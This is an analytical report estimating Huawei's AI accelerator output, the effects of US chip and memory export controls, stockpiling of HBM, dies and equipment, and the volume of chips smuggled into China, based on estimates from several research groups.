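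A 910C carries eight stacks of HBM, while the 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, carries four larger ones. Epoch AI uses an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. A full year at 30,000 would be 360,000 wafers. But capacity rises gradually, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the accelerator, so only about 100,000 wafers count towards 2026. These two adjustments cut the estimate of what Huawei can build with Chinese HBM by about three quarters.

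A packaging plant then joins the dies and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of attempts succeeded in 2024 and 2025. A failure wastes dies and memory that had already passed testing.

The last step converts accelerators into H100-equivalents. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and the H100 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as about 0.5. A 910C counts as about 0.8. These ratios are based on the chips' specifications. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C did about 60% of the work of an H100 in practice, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

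### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It built the figure from separate estimates for each source of memory, and the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
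| Ascend 910C | Stored and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half of these accelerators contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. It reads memory half as fast as a 910C, which is tolerable for prefill, the stage when a model processes a user's request before replying. Generating the reply depends much more on memory speed, so Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

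HBM limits production of the accelerators that can handle every workload. The dies for all 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 42,000 wafers at the yields in the first table, or 3,500 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below in 2026. Huawei would therefore need about 6% of that capacity, or 10% if the yield were only 20%.

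Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) supports these findings. It estimates that China could make enough logic dies in 2027 for about 1.2 million Ascends even with very poor yields and only a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity, and for more than 6 million with a 50% yield and half the capacity. Since the allocation only doubles between the two cases, these figures imply that the poor yield is about 20%. Rhodium Group expects HBM to limit the number of finished accelerators in either case. Electricity is not a constraint, although Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much of it as Nvidia's for the same computing power.

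Reuters reported in September that Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay, which indicates that HBM was scarce for them.

Less is known about what limits the 950PR. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that the 750,000 units would fall short of demand and that Huawei's ability to fill orders depended on SMIC. Huawei makes the chip on SMIC's newest process, N+3, which presumably accounts for only part of the 60,000 wafers a month. The bottleneck can therefore be HBM for one Huawei accelerator and wafers for another.

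The amount of Chinese HBM is the least certain number in the 2026 estimate. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If no Chinese HBM were available for the 240,000 accelerators in the table, and Huawei found no replacement, its output would fall by 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14%. The effect on forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would be much larger, because the stored foreign memory will be gone by then and the forecasts depend on CXMT's expansion.

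### What the equipment controls cost

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can print very fine patterns in a single pass. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up each fine pattern in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV model that some SMIC factories could still buy in 2025, can make 7-nanometre-class chips. They think it could probably make more advanced chips if the factory, or the state behind it, accepted lower throughput and yield.

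Extra lithography passes reduce throughput because they take up machine time. If a wafer needs 50% more passes, the same machines finish a third fewer wafers. Each pass also needs its own coating, etching and alignment, any of which can go wrong. Adding twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time would lower yield by 18%. These numbers are illustrative, and SMIC's real ones are secret.

SMIC's process is also less dense than TSMC's. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. A 400 mm² die designed for TSMC's process would need about 790 mm² on SMIC's. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the larger die would reduce yield from 35% to 13% and the number of good dies per wafer from 51 to 8. SMIC would therefore need about six times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number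 of good dies, even if it had no more defects and lost no time to extra passes. Wafer counts therefore understate the effect of the controls. On wafer counts alone, Rhodium Group puts TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres at more than 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC.

Huawei is raising chip performance by putting more silicon in each package rather than fitting more transistors into each square millimetre. Its roadmap doubles performance with each of the next two generations, from the 950 to the 970 in 2028, but Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise only 20% over that period. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more of them.

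Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies in its accelerators in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines for a two-layer stack. But both dies must work, so the yield of a stack is the square of the yield of a single die. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone processors would work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies.

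CXMT had about 250,000 wafers a month of ordinary memory capacity in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, but lacked the tools to convert those lines to HBM. An HBM stack needs vertical copper connections through each die and precise bonding between the layers. The United States restricts the best bonding machines, but CXMT can run older ones more slowly, and Japanese suppliers still sold it tools for the vertical connections. As long as HBM is the tightest input, a stricter rule on those tools would probably reduce accelerator output immediately, while a further cut in SMIC's wafers might not reduce it at all.

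Most equipment controls stop factories from expanding but leave their existing machines running. The MATCH Act would also push the Netherlands and Japan to restrict repairs and spare parts. Rhodium Group expects tools without that support to degrade and eventually fail. In the calculation, the number of wafers would then shrink over time instead of growing more slowly. An analyst would have to guess the rate of decline, which depends on how many spare parts Chinese factories hold and how many repairs local engineers can do.

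### Huawei compared with Nvidia

The CFR analysis compares the total computing power each company produces in a year. McGuire calculated these totals by multiplying assumed numbers of accelerators by the performance listed in the companies' published roadmaps.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei accelerators, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
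| Nvidia accelerators | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The widely quoted 5%, 4% and 2% come from the high case, which McGuire meant as a generous upper estimate. In the median case Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The share falls even as Huawei's output doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster than Huawei's.

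Epoch AI also estimates just under 4% for 2026, with an upper bound of 6%. The match with McGuire's high case is partly coincidental. He assumed 500,000 more Huawei accelerators and 850,000 more Nvidia accelerators than Epoch AI estimates, and these differences largely cancel out in the percentage.

For later years, Epoch AI considers only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, and it splits the gap with Nvidia into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times. This leaves Huawei about 100 times behind, with roughly 1 million H100-equivalents a year. The 2028 gap in total memory bandwidth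 is only 32 times, so Chinese companies may be less far behind in serving users than in training models.

When Epoch AI also tried adding ten times as much HBM in 2028, Huawei's output rose to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Producing that much would take about 11 million accelerators, nearly twice the number that Rhodium Group's most favourable case for logic dies allows in 2027. Dies or packaging would probably run out before HBM, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures are upper bounds if they do.

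Huawei's small share, which McGuire treats as evidence that the controls are working, is consistent with that claim but does not measure their effect, because Huawei would have trailed Nvidia without them. Patel and colleagues come closer to a counterfactual. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, compared with 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. This implies that the HBM shortage removes 94% of potential output. If Huawei instead makes 880,000 H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI estimates, the loss is about 78%.

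Even 78% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of the HBM controls. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million HBM stacks, nearly as many as Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators would use at eight stacks each, although Nvidia's stacks hold more. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had already sold their entire 2026 HBM output, so without the controls Huawei would have had to outbid American customers for it.

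Rhodium Group's December projection goes beyond Huawei and counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its 2027 projection, strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, raises the American compute advantage from 6 times to 12 times. If American compute is the same in both cases, these measures would cut the compute available to Chinese firms that year by about half.

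Under strict enforcement, the 2030 estimates range from 5 to 17 times, a factor of 3.4, entirely because of uncertainty about Chinese factories. That factor is as large as the difference between strict and loose policy if Chinese production grows slowly, and twice that difference if it grows well. Rhodium Group's ratios are much smaller than Epoch AI's because Rhodium compares stocks built up over several years and includes Nvidia chips in Chinese hands.

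### Chips for China made from shared inputs

The same kind of count can estimate what the United States loses when Nvidia makes chips for China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, compares the H200 with the B200, a newer chip that American customers want. Both use the same type of HBM stack. An H200 needs six and a B200 needs eight, so each H200 uses memory that could have gone into 6/8, or 0.75, of a B200. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion:

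0.75 × 4,500 / 1,979 ≈ 1.7

Each new H200 made for China displaces B200 output with about 1.7 times the H200's performance. In IFP's comparison with Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator, the lost output is nearly 2.6 times the H200's performance.

IFP calls this the maximum trade-off because it assumes that the supply of HBM can't grow. If extra orders led memory makers to produce more, the United States would lose less computing power. Its loss would be smaller than China's gain if new production supplied more than about 41% of the additional stacks. That is unlikely within a year, because new memory factories take longer than that to build, but quite possible over several years.

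The ratio also depends on which input is scarcest. An H200 has one large logic die and a B200 has two of similar size. If TSMC's wafers were the limit instead of HBM, each H200 would displace about half a B200 and the ratio would fall to 1.1. IFP found that TSMC's wafers, HBM and packaging were all sold out or oversubscribed in 2026, so it is hard to say which figure is right.

None of this applies to H200s that Nvidia has already made. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025 and produced about 250,000 more by March 2026. IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting the existing stock would take chips from American customers, although some of those customers might have bought them at the Chinese price of about $27,000. The evidence of a trade-off is much stronger for new production. When Nvidia paused H200 production in early March to wait for Chinese approval, it reportedly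 moved the capacity to its Rubin chips.

### How earlier forecasts did

Huawei does not publish how many accelerators it makes, so old forecasts can only be checked against newer estimates. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for comparison.

| Forecast | Year | Accelerators forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | 800,000 |
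| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 1.5 million |

The official US forecast was too low by a factor of four. McGuire called 800,000 for 2025 a very aggressive assumption, but it is now the central estimate. The agreement in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes many of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, where Patel works.

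Patel and colleagues were nearly right about Chinese HBM but wrong about how much it would limit Ascend production. They wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale use. Huawei then designed a version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory and planned to make 750,000 of them. They had assumed a fixed ratio of HBM to logic dies, as in Leontief models, and Huawei changed the ratio. Leftover and smuggled foreign memory accounts for most of the rest of the forecast's error.

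Huawei's reported plans were also inaccurate. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. Epoch AI's estimate implies 430,000 910Cs but about 3 million dies in total, at two per accelerator.

Forecasts for 2027 are also becoming outdated. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only the 950 that year. In September 2026, Huawei said that the 950's successor, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's best chip will be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027 also appears to be based on the 950. If the 960DT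 arrives on time with twice the 950's performance, Nvidia's best chip will be about 9 times as powerful as Huawei's. However, "ready" can mean samples rather than mass production, and the new schedule does not increase the supply of HBM.

### Prices, behaviour and error

Physical counts leave out prices, which have moved sharply. In September Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000. At $20,000, Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT, and at $37,000 it offers more than 6 times as much. A higher price doesn't change the count of accelerators, but it affects who can afford them and how much smugglers can earn by bringing in more memory.

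Prices also affect what CXMT decides to make. Manufacturers elsewhere have switched lines to HBM, and the resulting shortage of ordinary memory has raised its price and CXMT's revenue, so CXMT now gives up more sales revenue for each line it converts to HBM. In a model of the firm's behaviour, CXMT would weigh that loss against the price of HBM and any pressure from Beijing. In the physical accounts, the number of wafers CXMT will convert is an assumption.

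These accounts also depend on assumptions about how Chinese chip designers divide the available supply. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. Huawei's rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, which Tom's Hardware noted would require SMIC to shift capacity between important customers. Reuters found that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, had diverted chips meant for its own use to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such moves change Huawei's output without necessarily changing China's, so using Huawei as a proxy for the whole country can confuse the two.

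The calculation multiplies its inputs, so their errors compound. If five inputs each have a typical error of 20% in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result has a typical error of about 50%. If all five are 20% too low, the true figure is about three times the estimate. Independence is doubtful when analysts use wafer estimates from the same firm. Epoch AI publishes uncertainty ranges, which is better than giving a single number, but nobody has yet made enough forecasts of this kind to test whether the true figure falls inside such ranges as often as it should.

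Estimates of China's output in 2026 differ more widely than most of those ranges suggest. IFP calculated that 1 million H200s would give Chinese AI labs about four times as much computing power as China could produce that year, which implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* found that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total by more than 250%, so its baseline was at most about 360,000. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is 880,000. Adding 1 million H200s would make China's supply five times as large under IFP's estimate but only about double it under Epoch AI's.

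## Stockpiles and the timing of effects

About two fifths of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 comes from accelerators built with foreign memory left over from earlier years. The United States banned sales of that memory in December 2024, but Huawei has still not felt the ban's full effect. A single-period model can't represent this delay because it assumes a company uses whatever it buys in the same period, so the company loses the memory and the accelerators built with it at the same time.

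### Why buyers stock up

A company that expects a control weighs the cost of storing goods against the risk of having to do without them. If storing a memory stack for a year costs 15% of its price, mostly in interest, and a ban would make the stack worth ten times as much, buying ahead is worthwhile when the buyer thinks the chance of a ban within the year is above about 2%. In practice, cash, suppliers' capacity, and how quickly the goods go out of date limit how much companies stockpile.

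Chinese companies have usually had plenty of warning before controls took effect. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, count nine months in which American officials signalled that controls on HBM were coming, and the rule then gave suppliers almost another month to comply. Chinese companies often have longer to buy equipment. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match American rules six months late or not at all, so Chinese factories can order years' worth of machines from Japanese and Dutch companies while American companies can't sell.

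### The stock equation

The equation is simple bookkeeping:

stock next period = stock now + purchases − use

In an invented example, a company uses 1.6 million HBM stacks a quarter, enough for 200,000 accelerators. It holds 8 million stacks when a ban cuts off all its suppliers.

| Quarter after the ban | Stock at the start | Purchases | Use | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 million | 0 | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
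| 2 | 6.4 million | 0 | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 0 | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 million | 0 | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 0 | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stock keeps output unchanged for five quarters after a complete cut-off. A study of the first year would therefore find no effect, while a one-period model with fixed proportions would predict zero output from the start. Over two years, the company loses 600,000 of the 1.6 million accelerators it would otherwise have made, or 37.5%.

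The number of quarters the stock lasts is its size divided by the difference between quarterly use and new supply. If Chinese memory makers deliver 0.4 million stacks a quarter, the stock lasts almost seven quarters, after which output falls by 75% instead of 100%. If use grows by 20% a quarter and there is no new supply, the stock runs out before the end of the first year.

The company also chooses how fast to run the stock down. If it expects good Chinese HBM in two years, it may spread its 8 million stacks evenly over that time. Output then falls by 37.5% in the first quarter and stays at that level. The total loss is the same, but an analyst would date its start more than a year earlier.

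To defeat an export control, a stockpile only has to last until another source is ready. Huawei's stockpiles of dies and memory have fared quite differently by this measure.

### Logic dies

Dies and HBM stacks are used up in production, because each one goes into a single accelerator. Huawei obtained its foreign dies from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo, which bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million and McGuire at nearly 3 million.

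TSMC says it stopped making and selling these chips after October 2024. When a later teardown of an Ascend 910C found a TSMC die, TSMC said it was the same die investigators had examined that October, Notebookcheck reported. This is consistent with Huawei using up a stockpile, although a teardown can't show when Huawei bought the die.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Their shipment figures roughly agree with that date. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one. If 80% of packaging attempts succeed, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 used about 2.5 million dies. The roughly 400,000 left over would last about one quarter at the 2025 rate of use, or longer if SMIC supplied some of the dies used in those two years.

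Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to take over. If they were right, losing TSMC's supply barely reduced Huawei's output, and a model that removed TSMC in late 2024 would have wrongly predicted a collapse.

### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before suppliers had to comply with BIS's export controls on HBM. Grunewald and Akula count 6 million bought before BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and 7 million more before the compliance date of 31 December. After packaging losses, those 7 million stacks are enough for about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 560,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Some of the 7 million stacks would probably have shipped earlier if buyers had known that there would be no grace period, so the grace period did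 not add the full 7 million to China's supply.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 then used about 7.6 million, including those lost to failed packaging. Memory smuggled in during 2025 spared enough of the stock for another 150,000 of these chips.

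The remaining stockpile is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it had enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs, while with 90% it had enough for 410,000. Forecasts of when the stock will run out are therefore uncertain too. Patel and colleagues started from the same 13 million stacks and expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI models the stock as fully used during 2026, based on an assumption about Huawei's plans rather than inventory data.

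Prices offer some independent evidence. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said that a unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. It also reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. Huawei and Cambricon both raised their accelerator prices this autumn. Cambricon's indicated price for its next chip rose by 20% to 30% in two months, according to a Reuters report cited in *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026).

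These prices show that memory is scarce, but they are weaker evidence about whether the old stock has run out. Most of that stock is HBM2E, an earlier type that does not fit the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei could have some left and still be short of memory for its new accelerator. Memory has also become more expensive everywhere, for reasons unrelated to China.

CXMT is not yet ready to fill the gap. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that in late October the company planned to start making HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Unlike the stockpile of dies, the stockpile of foreign memory seems to have run down before a domestic replacement was available in quantity. The main effect of the December 2024 rule on Huawei should therefore appear in 2027, unless smuggling or CXMT's yields increase a great deal.

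### Machines that keep producing

A ban on new equipment stops a factory from expanding but lets it keep running its existing machines. If the factory has machines in storage, it can keep expanding until it has installed them all.

China bought a lot of chipmaking equipment before the rules tightened. It imported $25.9 billion worth in the first seven months of 2024, compared with $18 billion in the same months of 2023 and $21.6 billion in 2022, according to Chinese customs data reported by Mobile World Live. Spending by chipmakers worldwide fell by 9.8% in the first half of 2024. Reuters' *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear* covers a US House committee report, which calculated that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. These purchases were legal. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft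 estimates that up to 90 DUV lithography machines a year reached China, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026).

Chinese foundries bought some of these machines for new factories they were building to make older kinds of chips, not to stockpile them. Customs records don't show whether a factory installed a machine or stored it.

Patel and colleagues write that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, which BIS did not do. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. A Taiwanese newspaper's summary of a Financial Times report, *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), says that CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for the next three years of expansion. Both estimates can be right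 even though the second gives a later date, because a production line also needs etching, deposition and bonding machines, and expansion stops when any one type runs out.

Machines wear out, so chipmakers also stockpile spare parts. Pan found in *Tech war* that Chinese chipmakers were hoarding parts as well as machines before Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls in 2023. According to GDN Online, Lam Research could no longer service some of its etching machines in China after the 2023 restrictions, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura developed replacements for a worn part that holds the wafer in place. A Chinese factory can therefore keep running after its foreign parts run out if local companies learn to copy them, which is easier for some parts than for others. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* suggested that the December 2024 rule might bring allied controls on servicing and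 repair closer to the American ones. If that happened, output would fall sooner than a count of stored machines implies.

### Accelerators that age

Chinese companies also tried to stock up on finished accelerators. The Information reported at the time that Nvidia's Chinese customers ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Some wanted the chips to run DeepSeek's new models, and others feared a ban. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China, with immediate effect.

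Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that financial quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. At about $12,000 each, those sales come to roughly 380,000 H20s, equivalent to nearly 60,000 H100s in computing power but more than 400,000 in memory bandwidth. The rest of the orders did not add to Chinese stockpiles that spring. In September, Patel and colleagues thought Nvidia still had several hundred thousand H20s to sell. HBM buyers had almost a month after the announcement to collect their goods, while H20 buyers had no time, which probably explains much of the difference in stockpiling.

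Accelerators that reach China keep running after a ban, but they become less adequate for training leading models. McGuire reports that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year on average since 2018. At that rate, a fleet that could train a leading model in three months would, two years later, need more than four years to train the leading model of that time. Better algorithms slow this decline, and an old fleet remains useful for answering users' questions.

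A one-period model can get the timing of the effects of export controls wrong in either direction. It predicts the loss of accelerators that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) too early, because stockpiled HBM delays that loss. An estimate of a chip ban's first-year effect will miss most of the harm to training, which builds up as the installed chips age.

### How buying ahead misleads before-and-after studies

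Suppose a factory normally buys 100 machines a year, and a coming rule will reduce that to 80. The factory buys 30 machines early, so it buys 130 in the year before the rule and 50 in the year after. A researcher who compares the two years finds a fall of 62%, although the rule reduced purchases by only 20%. Comparing the year after the rule with a normal year still overstates the effect, because purchases fall from 100 to 50. The researcher gets the right answer only by adding the two years together, which shows that the factory bought 180 machines instead of 200, or 20 fewer.

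Chinese imports rose ahead of new US controls. Equipment imports reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, up 80% from about $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*. BIS announced new rules that month. If imports had then returned to $2.4 billion, a comparison with October would have shown a 44% fall even if the rules had no effect. Imports of finished chips also rose by double digits before the December 2024 rule, according to The Star's *Chip war* (2024).

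Firms may also stockpile for a control that is never imposed, then buy less afterward. If CXMT bought fewer tools in 2025 because it had stocked up for an Entity List decision that BIS didn't make, a researcher might attribute the fall to whichever rule BIS did issue. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu, which could reflect controls, existing stockpiles or stronger demand elsewhere.

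Stockpiling also distorts structural models through their base year. A model calibrated to 2024 treats a year of hoarding as normal demand, so it overstates how many foreign machines Chinese factories need.

A researcher can reduce the bias by starting the "before" period ahead of the first public signals, which for HBM means early 2024 at the latest, and by adding up purchases until buyers have used up their stocks. Measuring factory activity, such as the number of wafers started, would be better still, but Chinese companies rarely publish these figures. It is too soon to add up purchases of lithography machines because, according to the Financial Times, the memory makers won't have used up their stock until about 2029.

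## Estimates of smuggled chips and rented overseas compute

Unlike a stockpile, smuggled chips and rented overseas compute can keep coming for as long as someone finds it worthwhile to supply them. Together they may make up about half of the computing power that Chinese companies use. No government publishes figures for either, so analysts infer the amounts from court cases, sellers' advertisements, customs records and announcements of new data centres.

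### Counting smuggled chips twice

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of accelerators smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It estimates the flow both where chips leave the legitimate supply chain and where they reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass both points, so the two results should roughly agree.

Epoch AI also added up the export-side cases that prosecutors and journalists made public in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine tenths of the H100-equivalents. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued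 only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Nobody has proved most of these allegations in court, and some diverted chips may have ended up outside China. Epoch AI therefore discounts each case according to the strength of the evidence. It assumes that at least half of the Supermicro servers arrived, for example, but its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. A further discount of about 20% allows for inaccurate reporting. The last step allows for smuggling that nobody noticed:

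total smuggled = reported chips × share that reached China / detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 25% of all smuggling becomes public. This detection rate gives a total of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate starts inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Sellers advertise, so reporters can count them and ask how much they sell:

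total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller / share of chips that go through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, the total for the year is about 144,000. The full model also allows for a few very large sellers and for the surge in 2025 after the United States restricted the H20. Its median estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

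Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the first. The result is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired about 1.2 million through legal imports and its own production, so smuggled chips would be about a third of the compute inside the country. That share would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and well over half at the high end.

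The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own interval, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. But the estimates share several cases and much of the same journalism. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The combined median is close to the higher estimate, even though the lower one has more weight, because both distributions have long right tails and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median.

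### The detection rate

The export-end estimate depends more on the detection rate than on any of the court cases. A median of 530,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 25% implies that about 130,000 were detected, after the discounts. The table shows the estimates at other rates, with and without those discounts.

| Share of smuggling that becomes public | Total, with discounts | Total, if every reported chip reached China |
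|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 260,000 | 560,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch AI chose its 25% detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Neither the analogies nor this argument is evidence about chip smuggling. The 90% interval starts at 10% and ends at either 60% or 80%, because the main text and a note differ.

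A single detection rate for all cases may also be wrong. A scheme that moves $2.5 billion of servers is presumably easier to notice than a trader with a few dozen chips. If 60% of the volume in very large schemes becomes public but only 10% of the rest does, the same cases would imply about 420,000 H100-equivalents instead of 530,000, and most of the undetected chips would be in small consignments.

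Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch shows what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. The equivalent here is the share of chips seen on sale in China that also appear in the list of export cases. That share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly all, depending on whether the Supermicro scheme supplied the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025, which Epoch AI could not establish. The smaller cases on both lists don't help narrow the range, because both lists took them from the same articles.

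### How independent the other estimates are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025). Its median estimate is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Like Epoch AI, CNAS ran a simulation that extrapolates from known cases. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same servers.

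CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%, and 6% of the compute for serving users. Epoch AI's estimate of a third is much higher. The CNAS figures stop before 2025, when smugglers switched to newer chips with more than twice the computing power of an H100 and the restriction on the H20 gave buyers a new reason to buy smuggled chips.

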